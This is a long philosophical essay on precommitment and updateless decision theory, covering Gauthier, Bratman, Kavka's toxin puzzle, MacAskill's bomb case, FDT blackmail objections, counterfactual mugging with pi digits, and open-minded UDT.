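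The claim that the commitment is good by definition is also too strong. Suppose a person first hears of Omega's game today, after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss it would have been good to commit to paying, so the great commitment covers the case. But making the commitment now would cost her $100 and gain her nothing from this game. By her present beliefs, she would do better to make the same commitment with an exception for bets she already knows she has lost. The argument therefore supports making a general commitment early. It does not show that someone who has not yet made one should honour the commitments she would once have made, though an updateless agent would pay with or without an earlier commitment.

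The content of the commitment is also unclear. One reader asked whether he had just precommitted to "always saying $9" in a $10 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. This commitment would have been a good bet against people who give in but a bad one against people who had committed to refuse. To work out which commitment would have been good, he would need to know what the other players had committed to, and they may have been trying to work out the same thing about him.

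## Whether to carry out a commitment that has turned out badly

A union has threatened to strike unless its members get a pay rise, and the employer has refused. A strike would cost each member $2,000. Nothing forces the union to go ahead, and this is the last dispute it will ever have, so it has no reputation to protect. Making the threat may well have been a good bet, but that does not settle whether it is rational to strike now.

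An agent whom Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails faces the same question. The rescued hitchhiker at the cash machine is in a different position, even though paying the driver can do nothing more for her. She is alive because the driver foresaw that she would pay, so the $1,000 is the price of a commitment that worked. The union's and the agent's commitments turned out badly, and following through would leave them worse off than if they had never committed themselves.

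### Plans worth adopting

The basic argument for following through is that agents disposed to do so fare better on average. A union's threat to strike can be worth making if it usually wins each member a $500 rise, but it works only if employers believe the union will strike if they refuse. Employers who are good judges of character will believe this only when it is true.

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form a conditional intention, it is also rational to act on it when the condition is met. His book *Morals by Agreement* makes a similar case for cooperating with people who are disposed to cooperate in return. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that functional decision theory closely resembles the book's proposal.

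Carrying out a threat is hard to justify because its benefits come from making it. Once the employer has refused, striking cannot bring them back. Gauthier answered that an agent who weighs each act separately cannot make a sincere threat or promise, and so does worse than one who judges whole courses of action. He thought that since the point of deliberating is to do well, a rational agent should deliberate in the way that does best.

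In the 1990s he narrowed the claim, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if it can expect to do at least as well by doing so as it would have expected to do without the plan. The hitchhiker should still pay, because she would have died in the desert without her plan. The union should not strike, since striking would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

This restriction matters a great deal if precommitment is a bet. Every losing case fails the later test, so an agent should carry out its commitment only if it has won the bet. It would keep its $100 after tails, and Omega, foreseeing this, would give it nothing on heads.

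One could soften the test by applying it to a long-standing policy of making threats. If a union has made twenty threats, won nineteen rises and gone on strike once, each member is still $7,500 ahead. But this does not help a union whose first threat fails.

### When not to think again

Another defence of following through is that a rational agent may have no reason to reopen the question. Michael Bratman's account of plans, which Verbeek applied to Ulysses, is one version. Richard Holton developed another, in which a resolution is an intention a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. He regards weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily.

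Holton thinks it is reasonable not to reconsider a resolution when one faces the temptation it was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement is likely to be worse than when one made it. He thinks it is reasonable to reconsider if events have defeated the resolution's purpose, or if keeping it would cause great suffering that one did not foresee.

This is good advice about temptation, but it gives the union little reason to strike. The union's judgement is no worse than before, and it made the threat to win a rise that it can no longer get. Andreou notes that an agent can also act from habit or follow through on an earlier plan without thinking, and that such choices need not reveal what the agent prefers. But once the union's members have met to discuss the strike, they need a reason to vote for it.

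Bratman later proposed a test for agents who do reconsider. Roughly, a person has reason to stick to a plan if, once it is over, she would be glad if she had kept to it and would regret it if she had given it up. Ulysses meets this test because the next morning he will be glad that he went home, but the union does not, because its members would look back on a costly strike that won them nothing.

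### Rational irrationality

Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, held that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He then tells the robber to go ahead and kill them, and the robber sees that threats no longer work. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational.

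If someone offered a fortune to anyone who believed the moon was made of cheese, it would be worth taking a pill that produced the belief, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, the union may have been right to become the kind of union that strikes when employers refuse, even though striking is a mistake.

On this view, an agent that cannot bind itself is unlucky, but its reasoning is not at fault, as Arntzenius and his co-authors said of Eve. The view explains why a good average result need not make each act rational. Its practical drawback is that someone who accepts it, and whom others can read, will be unable to make a useful threat or promise without a drug or a device.

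### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) separates intending an act from doing it. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it, and if she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account hours before it is time to drink.

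Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $5,000. If she forms the intention and drinks, she comes out $995,000 ahead. She would do even better if she formed the intention, collected the money and poured the toxin away. But if she knows at midnight that she will pour it away, she does not intend to drink it. The puzzle also rules out outside incentives, such as hiring someone to punish her if she backs out.

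The billionaire differs from a predictor because he rewards the intention itself. If the vial broke at breakfast, she would keep the money. By the afternoon she can check her bank balance, so drinking would give her no further evidence that she has won.

Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, any more than they can form a belief for that reason. An intention rests on reasons for the act, and when the time comes she will have every reason not to drink. Gauthier disagreed. Drinking would leave her far better off than if she had never adopted the plan, so she should drink according to his later test. If she accepts that test, she can form the intention and win the prize. Under Bratman's test she should not drink, because by the next day she would wish she hadn't.

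*Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner 2024) uses a mathematical model to find the best action. Wapner judged the result irrational, and so useless to a rational player, but thought the failure revealed something about intention. Kavka seems right that most people could not win the prize simply by deciding to. Gauthier's position is still consistent, because a person who thought it rational to drink the toxin could easily intend to.

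### A deterrent threat that fails

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) had raised the same problem five years earlier, about threats that would be terrible to carry out. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a nuclear attack, which would bring a loss of 100. A sincere intention to retaliate would reduce the chance to 1 per cent. Retaliating would bring a further loss of 50, kill many innocent people and achieve nothing.

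The intention reduces the country's expected loss from 10 to 1.5. A bluff would reduce it to 1, but only if no spy or defector revealed it. If the attack comes anyway, the leader must choose between a loss of 100 and a loss of 150.

Kavka's main concern was morality. The thesis *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) sets out the principle he challenged, that if it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should they arise. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Dworkin discusses in *Nuclear Intentions*, argued against deterrence on the grounds that using nuclear weapons is impermissible. Kavka thought the principle fails when forming the intention prevents the disaster. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he writes that such intentions "may pave the road to heaven", because they can prevent serious offences without harming anyone.

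He also concluded that a rational and morally good leader may be unable to form the intention, because she knows she would have no good reason to act on it. In that case, he thought, it might be right for her to corrupt herself, which is the moral counterpart of taking Parfit's drug.

In 1984 Gauthier argued that retaliating is rational if it was rational to intend to retaliate. David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains* that he sided with Kavka, though he admired most of Gauthier's paper. He added that the moral and rational paradoxes become one if the stakes are so high that it would be immoral to pursue them irrationally. He also warned that deterrence is not always paradoxical. If retaliating would stop a second attack, for example, the leader has an ordinary reason to retaliate.

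Gauthier's later test corresponds to the first question in the table below and Bratman's to the second.

| Following through | Better off than without the plan? | Glad of it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses walks past the bar | Yes | Yes |
| The hitchhiker pays the driver | Yes | No |
| The billionaire's guest drinks the toxin | Yes | No |
| The country retaliates | No | No |
| The agent pays Omega after tails | No | No |

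Only Gauthier's original view or an updateless one supports following through in the last two cases. Bratman's test seems closer to how people think about regret, but a driver who knew that a stranded hitchhiker lived by it would leave him in the desert.

### The bomb in the box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) devised a case in which following through is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she forecast that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. If she had forecast Left, there would be no bomb. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again. According to functional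 decision theory, she should take Left.

The argument for this uses the break-even rule. Suppose that the agent could have bound herself before the forecast, and that the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw a bomb. Binding herself to take Left saves her $100 almost every time, because the predictor almost always leaves the box empty. It kills her if the predictor makes a mistake. If her life is worth $V$ dollars to her, this is a good bet when

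$$10^{-24}\,V<100$$

which means when $V$ is below $10^{26}$. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk is equivalent to losing far less than a trillionth of a cent.

The bet is good only because the predictor is so accurate. If avoiding the bomb is worth $10 million to the agent, she should bind herself to take Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 times. She should also bind herself to take Right if there is more than about one chance in 100,000 that the bomb will be there whatever the predictor forecast. One reader commented that somebody who saw the bomb would more likely have been misinformed about the predictor than have encountered one of its errors. Real people can rarely be sure enough of such a set-up, so even an updateless person would normally pay the $100.

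The case therefore tests what an agent with no such doubts should do in principle. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well, so pointing out that nobody is ever completely certain is no defence.

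Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, replied in the comments that the agent resembles a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one and cannot complain that the bet looks foolish now that she knows the result. In his view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and we should judge agents by how well they do under that account, in which an agent who would take Left almost never sees the bomb.

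Demski's comparison is a good defence of the policy because it shows that losing does not make the bet a bad one, but it does not show why the agent should give up her life once she has lost. Most gamblers have already put down their money when the dice fall, whereas this agent still has her life and can keep it by paying $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost and can walk away without paying.

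MacAskill's description is also ambiguous, as another commenter noted. He says that the predictor simulated the agent, but not what the simulated agent saw. A simulated agent that saw no bomb would take Left, so a bomb would mean that the predictor had made a mistake, and even an updateless agent should then take Right. Schmied's version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* avoids this ambiguity by specifying that Omega forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

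If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter imagined her reasoning selfishly that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation she will vanish whatever she chooses. An updateless theory cannot give this answer, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and cannot represent a preference about which person in them is oneself. The commenter thought this acceptable for an AI but a problem for humans, who plausibly have such preferences.

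Someone replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. The commenter answered that such a person could say she had never made that commitment, so Right was now rational for her. The other person agreed, so both accepted that a selfish agent, at least, need not act on a commitment she would have wanted to make but never made.

### Which agent does better?

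Schwarz objects to FDT with an example in which a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer only $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man will never be in this position again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

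*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a later defence of FDT, argues that if refusing leads to blackmail only once in a googol times ($10^{100}$), the tiny chance of losing $1 million is better than the near-certainty of losing $1 that comes with being willing to pay. Another defender told Schwarz that a follower of FDT would pay a less reliable blackmailer. With these amounts, the follower should pay if a refuser's chance of facing the threat is above one in a million. Schwarz correctly answered that reliable enough blackmailers remain possible, but this doesn't settle the disagreement.

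Both sides claim that their agents do better, but they measure this differently. Schwarz would compare agents across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. His opponents also count how often each kind of agent is blackmailed, and by that measure refusers do better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent could sensibly ask which kind does better in this sense, but says the answer depends on the environment. For example, if someone were punishing followers of FDT, the engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

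He also argues that an engineer could get the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so it would refuse without a new decision theory. One critic objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. But a proud agent does not count refusing as a loss, so it does not face the question of whether to follow through at a loss.

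Schwarz also argues against FDT with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably never have been born, and he values even a miserable existence. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT stays childless and happy.

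One reply was that the father's and son's choices are not alike, since the father's existence did not depend on his own decision. Schwarz said the son needed only a reason to believe they were alike. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because childlessness has different consequences for followers of the two theories. The case goes beyond ordinary precommitment whatever FDT implies here, because nobody can bind himself before his father's decision.

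A reader of Schwarz's post illustrated the dispute with small sums of money. In Schwarz's retelling, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she had worked out on Monday that FDT would require him to return it. This amused her, and otherwise she would have paid him only $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, because he then ends up with $11 instead of $10.

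Fred's case has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. The reader suspected that people accept leaving the $1,000 because the gift is so large and greed seems to deserve punishment, which may explain part of the intuition. But Fred's commitment gains him only $1, so his case is unsurprisingly less persuasive, and a defender of FDT can consistently tell him to pay.

### Acts, dispositions and policies

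MacAskill thinks that much of this argument confuses whether an act is right with whether a character, a rule or a way of deciding is a good one to have. In chess, the goal is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it.

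He argues that the answer to that question is much messier than FDT, because the best procedure for a person depends on what predictors and punishments exist in her world and on how much calculation her brain can handle. He proposes judging everything separately by its expected effects, which he calls global expected utility theory. In the causal version, it can be right to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail and still wrong to refuse. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because the disposition is rational and the act it produces is irrational, so no single thing is both.

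In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explicitly evaluate the output of a decision function rather than the physical act. Demski suggests evaluating the output for one particular input, such as the sight of the bomb, which avoids MacAskill's complaint about brains that cannot run the whole theory. He also denies that the best procedure, policy and acts can conflict. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should produce the best acts. A CDT agent that could choose a procedure for future problems would often choose FDT over CDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT.

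Parfit's answer to this kind of argument was that a theory can advise someone to stop following it without being false, just as it can be rational to take the drug. Demski's point still matters to people designing an agent or training themselves, because they must choose a procedure before knowing which problems they will face.

MacAskill's other objections concern which forecasts FDT covers. A predictor might base her forecast only on nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She is not running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT should probably take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation. Demski replies that it is not clear one should take one box against such a crude predictor. Precommitment gives the same recommendation as FDT in this case, since binding oneself would not change one's nationality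 or the forecast.

A deeper objection is that nothing determines whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It may be computing something different, or it may use the symbol to mean the opposite. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* assumes that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, which is what MacAskill doubts. Demski accepts that this is a serious unsolved problem but thinks it arises for other theories too.

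In the blackmail case, the disagreements separate as follows.

| Question | MacAskill and Schwarz | Schmied's commitment theory | Demski, Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it good beforehand to be someone who would refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is refusing now a rational act? | No | No | Yes |
| What should someone who had resolved to refuse do? | Pay | Refuse, out of loyalty | Refuse |
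| What should someone who had made no resolution do? | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The first row concerns a disposition, and nobody disputes it if the blackmailer is accurate enough. The second concerns how to use the word "rational". The last two rows concern what to do, so the dispute is not just verbal. Commitment theory agrees with MacAskill about rationality and with Demski about what a committed person should do, although Schmied thinks LessWrong's view is closer to correct. He admits that argument can't settle whether a person facing the bomb could stay loyal to her past self. In his telling, the man reaches for the other box, cannot bring himself to take it, and finally chooses to die.

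### Paying after tails

The last row is especially hard to settle in counterfactual mugging, because Nesov's agent first hears of the game after losing the coin toss. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is at least good evidence that the million is there, but paying after tails is evidence only that one is the sort of agent who pays. Since paying also costs $100, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse.

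The argument for paying is that the agent has learned nothing except that it lost. The game had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, and the agent could win the prize on heads only if it would pay on tails. Someone who thinks about the case before meeting Omega can see that paying is the better policy, and it would be strange to conclude this and still plan to refuse on the day. But someone who considers the case in advance can also commit herself in advance. The argument has less force for someone who has never considered the question until Omega asks for the money.

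The difference is easier to feel when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails and Omega now asks for one of her hands. Most people would accept that gamble before the toss. After tails, many who would pay the $100 would keep the hand, although the reasoning is the same. Either they are wrong to keep the hand, or they were willing to pay the $100 partly because it is a small sum.

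The agent would have a more ordinary reason to pay if she might be Omega's simulation, since her answer could then win the real person $10,000. If she cares about that person, she should pay when the chance that she is the simulation is above about 1 per cent. A selfish agent of the kind the commenter described would still refuse.

Judging dispositions instead of acts does not by itself give the agent a reason to pay. Schmied objects that MacAskill's global theory fails when the coin's result was determined in advance. If the coin landed tails, heads was never possible, so once the agent knows the result, being disposed to pay can only lose her $100. This is correct if she judges the disposition by what she now knows, but the disposition was a good bet given what she knew before the toss.

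## Which beliefs to commit from, and when to revise

An agent that pays Omega after the coin has landed tails is acting on the odds as they stood before the toss. Those odds are easy to accept because the story stipulates a fair coin. In other cases the agent has to supply its own prior, and a policy chosen in advance is only as good as that prior. Suppose a driver in Chicken thinks that 2 per cent of opponents never yield. She will commit to going straight, expecting to lose 0.2 a game, because swerving would cost her 1. If the true figure is 30 per cent, she will lose an average of 3 a game.

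An agent can wait for better beliefs before committing, but the information that improves its beliefs may also settle the bet. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 according to the beliefs the agent holds before the toss, but paying loses $100 according to those it holds afterwards. The agent has no neutral way to choose between the two moments, because it must judge that choice by its beliefs at some moment too, and each set of beliefs favours committing from its own moment. Going back to the agent's very first beliefs would include every bet, but those beliefs may be absurd.

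### A digit of pi for a coin

The problem is more acute when a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. To someone who has not worked out the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so the bet looks the same as the original one with a coin.

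An agent that can calculate the digit might try to cheat by planning to pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent calculates this and keeps its money. If the digit is odd, and Omega makes its prediction by running the agent's program, the program calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega hands over the prize. This plan would be worth $5,000, slightly more than paying honestly. Nesov rules it out by having Omega alter its copy of the program. Wherever the program would calculate whether the digit is odd or even, Omega inserts "even" and observes what the program does next. The cheat's program then does not pay, so the cheat gets nothing.

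One reader asked what Omega would do if the bet were on whether 1 is even. There seems to be no fact about what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the answer would depend on how Omega altered the agent's program. This objection is serious for the number 1, because so much else that the agent knows depends on it, but less serious for a remote digit of pi, which Omega can change while leaving most of the agent's knowledge alone. The difficulty disappears if Omega asks only what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, since anyone can run a program on a false message.

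*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, gives an argument for paying that treats precommitment as writing a program to act in one's place. Suppose an AI cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi but has to write a program that can, and will receive whatever the program wins. As in the sceptic's exercises with the coin, the AI decides only whether the program should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely should accept. The program must then pay even after it has proved that the digit is even, when the loss is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

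The difficulty is that more thinking can settle the bet. Thinking can't reveal how a fair coin will land, but someone who put off writing the program for an hour might work out the digit and, if it was even, write a program that refused to pay. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an account of 2013 discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the resulting conflict. An agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay, and one that finds it obvious should refuse. But a weak agent that had to write a strong one would write one that pays.

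Wei Dai had raised the same problem with a bargain between two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The millionth digit of pi is odd, so Omega gives the first AI control of a universe that could produce 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given the second AI control of a universe that could produce 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, because each would then have had an even chance of getting 10<sup>20</sup> of what it wants instead of 10<sup>10</sup>. The second AI now asks the first to honour this deal, although they never actually made it.

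If the first AI should agree, Dai asks how far back it has to go. It might also owe something under deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. One comment on the LessWrong post points out that the question is easier for someone deciding what kind of AI to write, because she can stop at what she knows when she writes it. Someone who has been thinking for years and wants to know what to do now has no natural stopping point.

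An agent can keep an old prior about mathematics and still use mathematics. The workshop proposed that the agent choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an answer directly. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on whether the digit is odd or even, which pays $100 for a correct guess and loses $100 for a wrong one. Under the old prior, guessing "odd" has an expected value of zero. Running a program that works out the digit and bets on the result wins $100 whatever the digit is, so the agent calculates. In the mugging, calculation cannot improve on simply paying, because Omega tests what the agent does when its calculation comes out even. The proposal does not settle which prior to keep. The prior has to include theories with hidden inconsistencies, such as ordinary arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi, and someone must decide how much weight to give each theory.

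### Learning against committing

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an agent faces the same trade-off over every fact it might learn. Knowing the fact helps it choose well in many situations, but if its choices depend on the fact, it may lose the advantage of a policy that doesn't depend on it. Suppose knowing a digit of pi would be worth $20 to an agent in a quiz, but the agent would refuse to pay Omega if it knew the digit was even. It should then choose not to learn the digit if its chance of meeting Omega is above 20/4,950, or about 0.4 per cent.

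An agent that could foresee the quiz could look up the digit for it and then forget the digit. If it could foresee Omega's exact offer, it could commit to paying and still learn the digit for use elsewhere. Soto worries that agents seldom know in advance where a fact will help or harm them, and may not even know which facts they will come across.

If an agent learns everything and then decides what to use, a rival can influence that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, just as a driver who swerves for anyone who keeps going lets them control her steering. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent made it in advance. Most agents will want to act on some of what they learn but not all of it. With three facts, there are eight ways to choose which ones may affect later acts, and with twenty there are over a million.

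Soto calls strict updateless choice a "very risky expected value bet", at least in contests like Chicken. A driver who commits because she expects timid opponents does very well against them but crashes into the rest. A driver who adapts to what she sees loses some contests but never crashes. Soto compares the first driver to a gambler who maximizes her expected wealth, and the second to a Kelly bettor, who stakes the fraction of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run.

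Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and each gambler can bet on heads at even odds. To maximize expected wealth, the second gambler should stake everything every time. After ten bets she will have about six times her original money on average, but she is more than 99 per cent likely to have nothing. The Kelly bettor stakes 20 per cent of her money each time. If she wins sixty bets out of a hundred, she ends with about seven and a half times what she started with. Soto suggests that agents who stake everything on their priors might also be less likely to survive.

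He also gives a reason to expect the opposite: agents who always adapt may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Suppose that two drivers each start with 20 points, a crash costs 10 and yielding costs 1. One opponent in twenty never yields, and the rest predict what a driver will do and go straight only if they expect her to yield. The driver who adapts loses a point every game and is certain to be ruined after twenty. The driver who always goes straight is ruined only if she crashes twice, so she has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving all twenty. The comparison with Kelly betting is therefore a good warning against staking everything on one commitment, but not a general argument for staying flexible. Kelly betting also assumes that the bettor knows the odds, whereas the driver may be wrong about hers, which makes a large stake more dangerous.

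### Knowing a fact without acting on it

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. He holds that learning means responding to news as one's earlier self would have wanted. An agent with the right policy can work out the digit of pi, use it to win the quiz, and still pay Omega, which fully resolves the choice between the two. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if somebody was going to punish it for knowing, and he expects punishing it to leave the punisher worse off.

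Soto agreed, and said he had been simplifying when he described updateless agents as scared to learn. As he had argued earlier, though, the agent must still decide in advance which facts may affect its choices, and the right decision depends on its prior. One reader suggested that information can never hurt an agent that can, at worst, do what it would have done without it. That is true according to the beliefs the agent held before learning the information, but those beliefs may be wrong.

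Another reader proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would ignore how the coin had landed when choosing its policy, but would use everything it had worked out by reasoning. It would pay Omega if the mugging depended on a coin toss, and refuse if it depended on a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not rush to commit before it had thought about its rivals. The reader accepted that the agent would lose money in mathematical muggings, which he thought were rare. If it expected one, it could use a commitment device, as CDT agents do.

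Soto doubts there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. A comment on the earlier LessWrong post gives the example of a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who solves the problem and opens the safe learns the fact by both calculating and looking. This objection does little damage, because the proposal needs only a workable line, and most cases are clear.

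His other, stronger objection is that even if everyone agreed where the line was, some agents might gain by refusing to update on computations. A rival could lock in a greedy demand before working out how others would respond. An agent that followed the proposal would then work out that the rival had done so, and would have to treat the demand as fixed. A commitment device might protect the agent, but the agent would have to choose the device before it had done much thinking, when it was most likely to choose badly.

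### Alice thinks of something new

The agents discussed so far give some probability to every possibility that matters, but an agent may also commit without having thought of the possibility that makes its commitment a mistake. Thinking of it later is called awareness growth. Ordinary updating cannot handle this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent has considered. An agent that commits earlier is likely to have overlooked more, so commitment races make the problem worse.

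Macé and colleagues illustrate it with their version of Chicken, in which Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first. At the start, she has thought only of opponents who choose the best reply to what they predict. She commits to going straight whatever she sees, and expects her opponent to swerve. When he drives on instead, she conceives for the first time of an opponent who never yields. He may enjoy crashing, he may have predicted her wrongly, or he may be committed to an idea of fairness that she has never come across.

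If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan, so she crashes and gets −10. A closed-minded agent may also be left without a plan, such as when it discovers a rule that makes the planned act impossible. If Alice is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to stubborn opponents at the outset. She then switches to the policy that would have been best under that revised prior, as long as it is consistent with what she has already done.

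Let $c$ be the revised probability that her opponent is stubborn. Going straight is worth $-10c$ and swerving is worth −1, so she should give up going straight if $c$ is above 1/10, as with opponents she already knew about. If she has no idea how common stubborn opponents are and gives the two kinds of opponent equal chances, going straight is worth −5, so she should swerve.

The revised prior differs from Alice's estimate of who is driving towards her now. Suppose that $c$ is 5 per cent. Going straight is then worth −0.5, and she should keep to her plan. But an ordinary opponent would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one still coming must be stubborn, and she is about to crash. Being open-minded corrects the odds of Alice's bet but still holds her to it after she has lost, just as updateless choice holds the agent who sees the bomb.

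### When open-mindedness invites exploitation

Now suppose that $c$ is 20 per cent, so Alice revises her policy and swerves. An ordinary opponent can predict that driving on will make her think of stubborn opponents and give way, so he drives on. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved.

| Alice's policy if he drives on | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a stubborn opponent | Average when *c* is 20% |
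|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can do best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's best policies after the discovery do worse against that adversary than its earlier ones. Alice is exploitable here because her revision turns a win against ordinary opponents into a loss of 1.

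She cannot treat the two kinds of opponent differently, because she sees the same thing in both cases. She must go straight to avoid exploitation, but by her revised prior that is the worse policy whenever $c$ is above 1/10. The better policy then lets ordinary opponents take advantage of her. She can avoid exploitation and follow the better policy only if stubborn opponents are rare enough for her original plan to have been a good one.

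An agent could be open-minded except when revising would make it exploitable. In this game, such an agent would go straight and lose 2 on average. Macé and colleagues reject this version because it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and they seem right. By swerving, Alice gets 1 less against the four in five opponents who would otherwise have yielded, but 9 more against the fifth. Like buying insurance, swerving is worthwhile even if some people profit from her doing it.

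An agent may still have reasons to become closed-minded. A fixed policy is easier for opponents to predict than one that may change, so it can deter them better. This brings back the pressure to commit early, before the agent has discovered what it is missing. An agent might also close its mind because reconsidering takes too much computing power, or because it expects to pick up beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.

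The result also depends on how Alice chooses $c$. A popular rule for awareness growth, reverse Bayesianism, requires her to keep the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose she thought her opponent was 60 per cent likely to be a local driver and 40 per cent likely to be a visitor, and she now gives 20 per cent to a third kind of driver. The rule reduces the first two figures to 48 and 32 per cent. Critics reply that the discovery may be evidence about the old possibilities. Learning that there are stubborn drivers might make Alice suspect that she is on a road that visitors avoid. Even if the rule is sound, it doesn't tell her what probability to give the new possibility, and whether she should swerve depends on that probability.

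Soto, who discussed the idea with its authors, thinks it doesn't remove his trade-off. The idea helps an agent work out which partial commitments look best given what it knows now, but that knowledge may still be missing something important.

### Paying Omega every week

Abram Demski thinks that an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) may also need to revise a prior that already includes everything relevant. His *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, and it lands tails. Omega then asks the agent for $100 every week forever because of that one toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid on tails.

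After a year, an agent that keeps paying has lost $5,200, and it would have gained $520,000 if the coin had landed heads. Judged by the original prior, paying is as good a policy in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more so if a digit of pi had been used as the coin.

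Some readers were willing to keep paying Omega. One compared the case to a single mugging paid in regular instalments, and another pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant between visits. They are right that repetition alone does not change the argument. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and that another example in the same essay works better.

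In that example, an agent's prior gives it a 50 per cent chance of living on Earth and a 50 per cent chance of living in Lizard World. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything, which includes refusing to pay Omega after tails. An updateless agent that finds itself on Earth still gives Lizard World half the weight. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the $4,950 that a policy of paying is worth on Earth, the agent will refuse to pay Omega, even though it will never receive the reward. If the chance of Lizard World were only one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million would have the same effect.

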